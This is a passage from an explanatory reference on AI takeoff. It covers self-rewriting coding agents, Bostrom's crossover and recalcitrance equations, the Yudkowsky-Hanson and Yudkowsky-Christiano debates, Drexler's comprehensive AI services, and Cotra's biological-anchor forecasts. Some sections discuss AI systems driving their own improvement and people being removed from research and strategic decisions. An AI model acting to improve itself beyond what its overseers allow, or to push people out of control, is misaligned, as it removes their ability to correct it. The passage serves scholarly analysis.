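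An agent that scores higher is not necessarily better at improving itself. In the Polyglot run, one model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rewrote the agents and another (o3-mini) took the test, so the score did not directly measure skill at rewriting. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its descendants improved early on and then levelled off, while the agents that inherited earlier improvements kept gaining, so some of the improvements also made agents better at improving themselves.

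This is arguably a seed AI by Yudkowsky's 1999 wording, if "its own source code" means the Python program. It is mostly weak self-improvement by the distinction he drew in 2002, because the model that does most of the reasoning stays fixed, as do the archive and the rule for choosing parents. When the researchers replaced the best SWE-bench agent's model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 59.5 per cent, higher than rewriting had achieved in the original run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed model limits the system. Yudkowsky's list of stopping points did not include this limit.

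Other systems can edit more of the surrounding software. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its training script and so replace the model, but they left this out because training is expensive. Their SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two rounds in parallel, or roughly eight hours per new agent. If each round required a month of training, 80 rounds in succession would take more than six years. To go faster, a system would have to test its ideas on small models first and decide which results to trust, as human AI researchers do.

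## The crossover point: when a system mainly improves itself

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "the crossover" as the point after which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by other people's work on it. This milestone comes later than a seed AI's first useful change to its own code, which can happen while its programmers still do nearly all the improving.

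Crossover is one of several landmarks on Bostrom's curve of machine intelligence over time. His takeoff begins when a system roughly matches the general reasoning of an ordinary adult with access to the usual books and software. It ends at strong superintelligence, far above humanity's combined ability in 2014. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, largely because of the feedback after crossover.

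### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom explains the speed of a takeoff with one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes, and it can fall as well as rise. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the corners are easy to find and the next pieces are harder, but the last few are easy again because few places are left.

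The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At the crossover point, the system begins to contribute more than the other two combined. Bostrom requires this to hold across all significant dimensions of improvement, but he adds in a note that there may be no sharp point, and that the system might gradually overtake the outside researchers on one task after another.

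*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, treats the relation as true by definition. The argument therefore depends on how the two terms change around human level. Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might drop there. For example, developers could buy far more computers for a program once it had proved its worth. A machine that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but much faster, could also read the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

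In the discussion of the guide, one participant asked why developers would have left such easily available resources unused until then. This objection has held up well. Language models learned to read by training on a large part of the internet with enormous amounts of computing power, so their developers had already used both resources.

### Growth after crossover

Let *x* be the ratio of the system's effort to all outside effort, so that *x* = 1 at crossover. Suppose outside effort stays fixed and the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence. Total effort, in units of outside effort, is then 1 + *x*.

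If recalcitrance is constant,

d*x*/d*t* = *r*(1 + *x*)

where *r* is a constant, and growth is exponential. Each gain adds to the effort behind the next gain in the same proportion.

If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence,

d*x*/d*t* = *r*(1 + *x*)*x*

and growth reaches infinity at a particular date, as in Solomonoff's equation. Bostrom works through this case with a system that outside effort alone would double every 18 months, which makes *r* equal to (ln 2)/18 per month. The first doubling after crossover takes 7.5 months, and the infinity comes 18 months after crossover. He expects physical limits to intervene before then.

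Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adds a case in which recalcitrance rises along with intelligence. If it rises in direct proportion,

d*x*/d*t* = *r*(1 + *x*)/*x*

and the rate settles down to a constant, so growth becomes linear. The following table uses Bostrom's value of *r* for all three cases, which means that all three systems are improving at the same speed when they reach crossover.

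| Intelligence relative to crossover | Recalcitrance falls | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 months | 13 years | about 2,150 years |

An observer at crossover could not tell these systems apart by their speed. An observer who knows that a system does most of its own improving can therefore predict little about what comes next without also knowing how recalcitrance will change.

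The equations also don't change at *x* = 1. With falling recalcitrance, a system whose own effort starts at a tenth of the outside effort reaches crossover in 44 months, compared with 60 months if it contributed nothing, so the acceleration is well under way before crossover. Bostrom's illustration ignores the system's own work until crossover and then adds all of it at once, which makes the change look more abrupt than it is.

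Bostrom says that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort rose quickly enough, so Benthall is wrong to write that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. How much is moderate depends on the period in question. If recalcitrance rises as the tenth root of intelligence, intelligence eventually grows more slowly than an exponential, but its growth still approaches the tenth power of time, which could make a system far more intelligent.

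Benthall also argues that recalcitrance must become very high for one essential skill, prediction. An agent can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get more. Benthall concludes that an agent could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms. However, the limits on accuracy and speed matter only if a human-level system would be near them, and Benthall doesn't estimate how near it would be. The point about evidence is stronger, since AI research also depends on experiments that take time and chips.

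### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers an AI that invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. It might use its intellectual work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which it then uses to do more intellectual work. He calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asks whether they are large enough to sustain the process.

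He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its key number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1, a chain reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium, but he uses *k* as shorthand for three positions on AI:

- **Below 1, a fizzle.** Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If *w* units of work buy only log(*w*) units of improvement, then 1,000 units buy 6.908. Reinvesting those raises the figure to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
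- **Slightly above 1, combustion.** The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. AIs would join it gradually and speed it up, and no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science.
- **Far above 1, an explosion.** Human beings have never been able to spend the gains from farming or science on larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent investments, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

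Yudkowsky cites human evolution in support of the third position. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more selection. He admits that this argument is very oversimplified. The evidence also comes from natural selection acting on brains, and an engineer who has already made the easy improvements to a program may see quite different returns.

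The reactor also shows that the return on each cycle does not by itself determine the speed of growth. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had been immediate, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. AI research also has both short and long delays. A better tool for agents that are already running can help the same day, but a better training method helps only after somebody trains another model.

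*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this kind of delay in a mathematical model. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the gain from recursive improvement with how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Self-amplifying improvement begins when a system crosses a stability boundary, which does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

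Crossover is different from the point where feedback becomes strong enough for an explosion. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents made every change to their own Python code from the first round, so for that code the system was past crossover almost immediately, yet no explosion followed. Conversely, in Bostrom's falling-recalcitrance example, the feedback is already strong enough for an explosion while people still do most of the work.

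Estimates of the returns remain very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI progress feeds back into research. AI can become able to do a larger share of research tasks (capability), or it can produce more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does (efficiency). The estimated return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both central estimates meet the paper's conditions for an explosion, but the efficiency estimate is only just above 1, and the intervals are too wide to establish whether the true returns meet those conditions.

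The same paper criticizes models that reduce research to a single quantity of effort. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Optimization power has the same problem, because weighting effort by quality still assumes that enough mediocre work can always replace excellent work.

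### Hanson's reply: an economy of tools and firms

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated these questions with Yudkowsky in a series of 2008 blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson accepts that tools can improve tools, but he doubts that a small team could keep such a cycle to itself and overtake everyone else.

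Hanson asks readers to imagine a venture capitalist who receives a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the main improvements secret and continue improving the tools until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson thinks bursts of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

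Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By Hanson's account, the team understood the most powerful invention of the century years before others did, and used its own tools to develop more. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved it. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

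*Superintelligence 6* gives a calculation that helps explain why such cycles are usually weak. Suppose Google makes searching 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so they make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be substantial only if Google's products did nearly everything its employees depend on.

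Yudkowsky answers in the debate that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse and hypertext, could not redesign the most important part of the process, the brains that did the inventing. This is the weak self-improvement he had described in 2002, and he again argues that past growth rates would be a poor guide to an AI that could redesign whatever does its thinking. He concedes that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might only shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years.

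Hanson replies that this theory fits the historical record badly. Farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did, although neither changed the brain. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. This is a fair objection to using history to support Yudkowsky's theory. But we can't infer from it what would happen if the brain did change, because that has never happened on the timescale of human history.

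Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's book. He asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at software innovation than everyone else combined. He argued that if better software makes software easier to write, outsiders benefit too, and that a project that isolates itself to protect its lead gives up the revenue that would help it grow. He also considered intelligence a collection of many mental modules, with no single place where a project could improve them all.

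Large language models count against that last claim, because one change to training can improve performance on many tasks at once. The rest of the objection still applies, because AI companies sell access to their models, hire one another's staff and learn from published research, so much of any gain spreads. But Hanson is mainly asking whether one project can pull ahead of the world, whereas Yudkowsky's *k* also applies to a global population of AIs. Returns could be high enough for an intelligence explosion even if no single project pulls ahead.

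### What "mainly" measures

One way to measure a system's part in its own improvement is to ask how much progress would disappear without it. Suppose that AI research runs *m* times as fast with AI as without it. In the time that produces one unit of progress with AI, people alone would have produced 1/*m*. AI's counterfactual share is therefore

1 − 1/*m*

This is 20 per cent when *m* is 1.25, 50 per cent when *m* is 2, and 80 per cent when *m* is 5. On this measure, AI passes crossover when *m* passes 2. The calculation is this reference's own, not Bostrom's. It agrees with his definition if human and machine effort add together and recalcitrance is the same with or without the AI, because total effort at crossover is then twice the outside effort.

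Whether a company has reached the crossover point depends on which kind of progress one counts. With Redwood Research's constants, its staff would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the rate of software progress, and 5.3 times as fast to double the rate of overall capability progress. A company with a speedup between those two figures would have passed the crossover for software but not for AI as a whole.

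The shares become ambiguous when progress requires both people and AI. In the ten-week project from the discussion of Amdahl's law, AI makes five weeks of coding instantaneous. The project runs twice as fast, so AI's counterfactual share is 50 per cent. But the AI cannot choose the question or interpret the results, so without people there would be no project, and their counterfactual share is 100 per cent. The two shares add up to 150 per cent because progress that required both is credited to each.

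The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, avoids this double counting. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. If the people come first, they produce 1 unit and the AI adds another. If the AI comes first, it produces nothing, and the people then add 2. On average the AI adds 0.5 of the 2 units, or 25 per cent. If the AI made research ten times as fast, its share would be 45 per cent, and no speed-up could bring it to half while the AI could produce nothing alone. By this method, AI passes the crossover point when it would make faster progress without people than they would without it.

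That milestone is much harder to reach than a doubling of speed. The first method is useful for estimating how much AI has already accelerated research, while the second comes closer to Bostrom's idea of a system that drives its own improvement. A third method, counting the tasks or lines of code that AI completes, could put AI's share above half even when removing AI would slow research only slightly.

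### What "itself" refers to

When a current model helps build its successor, its own weights usually stay the same. For his purposes, Bostrom treats improving oneself and designing a successor as equivalent. If two systems improve each other, he suggests treating them as parts of one larger system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise counts it as recursive self-improvement whether an AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system.

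This works for calculating growth if "the system" means a line of models and the software around them. The line's research ability then rises in steps, because one model's work adds to it only when the next model is ready to use. A model could do most of the work on its successor, but people might still have to do most of the work on the model after that if the successor was bad at the kinds of problems that remained.

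The definition of "the system" also determines what counts as outside help. Suppose ten equally capable companies have automated all their research and share every result. Each gets about a tenth of its progress from its own AI and the rest from the other nine companies. No single company's system has passed crossover, because most of its improvement comes from outside, even though people no longer contribute. If "the system" means all ten companies' AIs together, it passed crossover long ago.

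## Automating the research process instead of building one self-improving agent

In the late 2010s, Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano wrote about machines taking over the steps of AI research one by one, rather than a single program rewriting its own code. Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion without a self-modifying agent. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that machines would be mediocre but already useful at improving AI before they were excellent at it.

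### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, builds his case on a short argument:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI R&D that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI R&D.

The conclusion follows, but the argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler offers as a hypothesis. Anyone who thinks machines will never choose good research questions will reject that premise. The argument also contains no dates or order of events. Drexler considers it a strength that his model needs no assumptions about which tasks machines take over first, or how quickly.

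Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. His standard example is language translation. A translation system turns one text into another, and though it might need deep knowledge of history or chemistry to do this well, it doesn't need to make plans about the world. Building a better translation system is a separate bounded task, which a different service could do. If the services together can develop any new service that people ask for, Drexler calls them comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means a single system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

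AI R&D can be automated one task at a time because its tasks are only loosely connected. Inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips are different jobs, and none requires a system that can do everything. By 2017, programs were already searching for better training settings and arrangements of a network's parts. People still had to define each search space, the options a program could try, and Drexler expected this work to depend on human insight for some time.

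His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an older example. People who built neural networks used to derive the formulas for adjusting a network's numbers during training by hand, for each family of models. Software such as Theano automated this algebra and made a specialised practice widely accessible. Theano greatly improved AI research without modifying itself or having any goals.

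Drexler also asks what would happen if someone could build a self-improving agent. Such an agent would have to be good at developing AI, and its weaker predecessors would have been fairly good at it too. Their developers would already have used them for ordinary research tasks, so research would speed up before the agent existed, and the agent would add little to what the services could already do. Drexler also argues that packing all of AI development into one autonomous agent would be harder than leaving it spread out, because drawing a boundary around a system doesn't simplify its contents. He doesn't claim that nobody will build such agents, and he warns that advanced services could make them easier to build.

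### Would one general system do better?

Richard Ngo, who discussed the framework with Drexler several times, published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he argued that it is harder to ensure that more powerful services are safe, and harder to combine less powerful ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

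People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so Ngo argued that if many services need similar abilities, it should be more efficient to put those abilities in one system that can also pick up new tasks quickly. He accepted that such a system could be made of parts, but he thought training would find better parts than engineers could specify. In 2019, networks that learned a whole task from start to finish were already beating other approaches.

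Large language models have mostly proved Ngo right on this point. One network can translate, write code and summarise papers without anyone having designed a separate module for each task. But companies use these networks much as Drexler described. Each released version is a fixed piece of software, many copies of it do limited jobs, and a separate process trains the successor. Drexler's argument about recursive improvement also doesn't require the services to be separate systems, because automating research tasks speeds up research whether one program does them all or many programs each do one.

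Ngo's doubts about dividing up tasks are more damaging. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He could not see how to split this understanding between services, or how a service that had it would work with another that wrote essays. Choosing the next experiment looks similar, because it draws on everything a team has learned so far. Owen's interviewees said that this kind of planning takes little time and matters a great deal, so progress may depend most on the work that is hardest to divide.

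### Christiano's continuity argument

Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Christiano as the heir to Hanson's gradualism. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. It also argues that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast as the better version would produce.

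Christiano argues that before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it and will already be speeding up research. Investment incentives support the same conclusion. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because the investors would collect six months of enormous profits.

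He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year.

The name "slow takeoff" is misleading. If successive doublings of output take eight, four, two and one years, the takeoff counts as slow, although output grows eightfold in the last seven years. In a fast takeoff, annual growth might stay near 3 per cent until AI suddenly doubled output within a year. Christiano argues that a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner, in the sense that they come before superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that this comparison assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, when people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later.

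World output is also a poor measure of progress in AI research. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep economic growth on its usual path even as AI becomes very capable, since an AI that excels at building houses still can't build them where the law forbids it. A laboratory could automate all of its research while most of the economy carried on as before. Economic figures might then jump suddenly after gradual progress inside the laboratory.

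In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed a test closer to research. Christiano proposed watching for an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. He meant the output of the whole field, with all the real bottlenecks included, so an AI that halved the time needed to write a paper would not qualify if nothing else went faster. This doubling is the crossover point on the counterfactual measure.

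Christiano expects progress to speed up around the point where AI contributes as much as people do, but over about a year rather than weeks. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress a year and AI's yearly contribution doubles every year. The total is 1.5 units the year before AI matches people, 2 the year it does, 3 a year later and 5 the year after that. Better AI should also shorten the doubling time. Christiano suggested that research speed might double again after six months, then after three. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into the year after the first one. His slow takeoff can therefore end in an intelligence explosion, and he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens before it.

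### Could a missing ingredient still cause a jump?

Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions usually come first, but he points out that "before" could mean five years or five days. People went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI in some 10,000 years, a very short time on the scale of evolution. Christiano's premises give the order of events but not the time between them. His estimate of a year comes from extrapolating how quickly AI is becoming more useful, so it depends on that trend continuing.

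Yudkowsky also argues that a design with 95 per cent of the ingredients may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. He knows of no earlier company that had most of Amazon's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much. His main example is the chimpanzee, which he estimates has at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 per cent of our impact on the world.

Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can. If some general ability is very valuable, he argues, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get a weak form of it early. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can unlock a huge range of skills at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. That seems right, but one case shows only that such a jump is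 possible, and it is little evidence of how likely the jump is when thousands of engineers are deliberately looking for the ability.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also read the history of Go differently. By Yudkowsky's count, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained few new ideas but still broke the trend in performance. Christiano guessed that progress would look smooth after adjusting for the increase in spending, since a large team had taken over a problem that single programmers had worked on. He admitted that he didn't know the history in detail. He expects trillions of dollars to go into AI research before any takeoff, which would make a similar surprise much less likely.

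Yudkowsky's remaining objection is an analogy to a nuclear reactor, where a small rise in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. But when the factor is just above 1, growth is fast only if the cycles are short. At 1.001, doubling takes 693 cycles, which would be 58 years if a cycle of AI research lasted a month. A sudden takeoff would need the factor to jump well above 1, or the cycles to become very short.

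Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started doing so. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance overall.

### Measuring partial automation

Observers can track the automation of research by listing its tasks and recording which ones machines do, and how much faster each has become, long before machines do them all. By contrast, it would mean little to say that a seed AI was 40 per cent finished. Drexler recommended watching the automation of AI R&D as a leading indicator of faster progress, and later forecasters made the share of automated tasks a variable in their models.

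Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress, and asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested plotting how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be cool to measure, but not obviously relevant to anything important. Forecasters now estimate software progress in a similar way.

Figures about code are the easiest to collect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80 per cent of the company's production code. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Neither figure measures Christiano's doubling. Suppose that 80 per cent of the code corresponds to 80 per cent of coding time, and that coding used to take half of all research time. AI would then be doing work that used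 to take 40 per cent of research time. Under a strict reading of Amdahl's law, research would go at most 1.67 times as fast, even if the AI did its part instantly.

These figures fit what Christiano predicted in 2021, when he considered OpenAI's coding model Codex not yet useful. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and thought they would greatly speed up coding well before anything more dramatic happened. The figures can't show whether the later steps will be as gradual. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are transforming research jobs but argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. Code counts also might not detect Yudkowsky's threshold.

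### The last task, and who directs the work

Drexler expects people to move from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results. Those jobs, along with inventing new search spaces, could plausibly be the last that machines take over, but he doesn't rank them. The order matters because the work people still do limits how fast research can go. If people keep a tenth of the original work and machines do everything else instantly, research goes ten times as fast. If a new model could then do the last tenth as well, that limit would suddenly disappear.

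Christiano thinks people will be adding only a little by the time they leave the research process. Suppose an AI can already choose experiments, but its choices teach the company half as much as a person's would. If the process with people runs ten times as fast as the original, the company does better keeping them until the process without them runs more than twenty times as fast as the original. It would remove them when the two arrangements were about equally productive, so productivity wouldn't jump. This argument applies only if the AI can already do the last human task badly. If it can't do the task at all, the bottleneck remains until a new model can.

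Christiano's test also doesn't depend on who is in charge, and he said it would be fine if the AI worked alone. Drexler wants people to guide applications closely, but he thinks basic research needs little human intervention, because a better algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody uses it. He also expects machines to take over tactical decisions while people keep strategic ones, where speed matters less and people can evaluate a machine's advice.

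A laboratory chooses experiments every day, and each delay leaves chips idle, but together these choices determine what kind of AI it builds. Ngo expected strong pressure to remove people from such decisions. In his example, a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice is no longer needed. He also thought that an AI service able to coordinate all the others would need broad knowledge of the world and long-range plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

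*RSI Is the New AGI* summarises three possible futures for AI development that Anthropic described in 2026. In the one Anthropic judged most likely, AI continues to accelerate software engineering while people keep control of model research. People would still choose the experiments, and faster engineering would keep increasing the pace at which they do so.

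## Transformative AI: a milestone defined by its effect on the world

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition specifies the size of the effect but not the kind of system that causes it, so it could cover a single general agent or a collection of services like Drexler's. Transformative AI can arrive well after research is automated, as can takeoff by Christiano's output-based measure.

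### Karnofsky's two definitions

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adopted the term as it prepared to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the organisation compares causes by how many people they affect and how deeply. He therefore began with the most significant developments in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and asked whether AI could lead to something comparable. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition at least that significant. Under his more detailed definition, an AI system has to meet at least one of these conditions:

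- **Science.** It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology, and people eventually give that technology most of the credit for such a transition.
- **Jobs.** It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and for roughly what people cost.
- **AI-centred technology.** It is something like surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is itself the main cause of such a transition.

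Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other. The jobs condition doesn't require any effect on the world, so an AI could meet it on the day its training finished.

Defining the milestone by effect let Karnofsky set aside debates about whether a machine could be conscious or have emotions, and include systems with large gaps in their abilities. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously and still be unable to do many things people find easy, so it wouldn't count as AGI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly criticizes terms such as "human-level AI" for implying that people should mostly worry about systems that are human-like or very general.

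A broader definition can be met in more ways, which also makes an early date more likely. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. He relied heavily on conversations with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the probability.

### Cotra's biological anchors

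Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a more measurable definition than "as important as the Industrial Revolution", so she chose a growth rate. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* quotes her definition as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. An economy that had doubled every 25 years would then double every two and a half years, growing by about 32 per cent a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* puts her threshold at roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

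Filan (2021) asked Cotra, in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, whether a definition based on impact was concrete enough to work with. Cotra agreed that its lack of concreteness was a drawback and said that she and her colleagues had more specific systems in mind. Her main example was a "virtual human", a model that can do what a remote worker does about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She considered such a model sufficient for a tenfold acceleration but not quite necessary.

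In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, using the human brain as her reference point. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second. If each firing is worth one to ten arithmetic operations, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she assumed that the model would need ten times as many operations per second.

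For most of her estimates she used the formula

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. *P* is the number of adjustable values in the network, and *KP*^*α* is the number of trials a network of that size needs. *H* is the length of each trial, measured as the subjective seconds of work needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. *H* might be about a second for a model that completes sentences, but months for one that learns to run research projects, and each trial would then take millions of times as much computation. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

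She combined six anchors, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises with their weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with trials of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
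| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with trials of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with trials of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six were much too low. For comparison, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took around 10²³ operations to train.

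Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the training run. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

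This calculation does not use the tenfold growth rate. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI, and that seems right. Her model estimates when a company could afford to train an AI about as capable as a person. Whether such an AI would multiply growth by ten is a separate judgement.

### How the forecast has aged

Cotra's forecasting method has held up better than the date it produced. Scott Alexander reviewed both in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using figures from a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra's forecast, and a later model by Tom Davidson that reused her anchors, predicted that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 30 per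 cent more efficient each year, when efficiency roughly tripled.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model. Later research found that the measured pace can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

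An error in an annual growth rate compounds. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and a transformative model as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes nearly 22 years, and if it grows 10.7-fold, less than 12. Counting from 2020, that means about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one.

These corrections concern how fast compute grew. Until somebody trains a transformative model, it is much harder to check whether the anchors were right about how much compute one needs. Alexander finds that they fit his sense of how far AI has come and how far it has to go, though he says this might be luck. The strange anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with trials of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

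Karnofsky also defended the anchors in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. But they did poorly as a bound on how early transformative AI could arrive. Cotra's calculation gave only about an 8 per cent chance of it before 2030, whereas Davidson's version with the corrected growth rates gives a median of 2030.

### PASTA, and a lower bar in 2022

Karnofsky returned to the science condition five years after he wrote it, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), which focused on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called this PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It could be one system or many, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors, and "manager" AIs dividing up the work.

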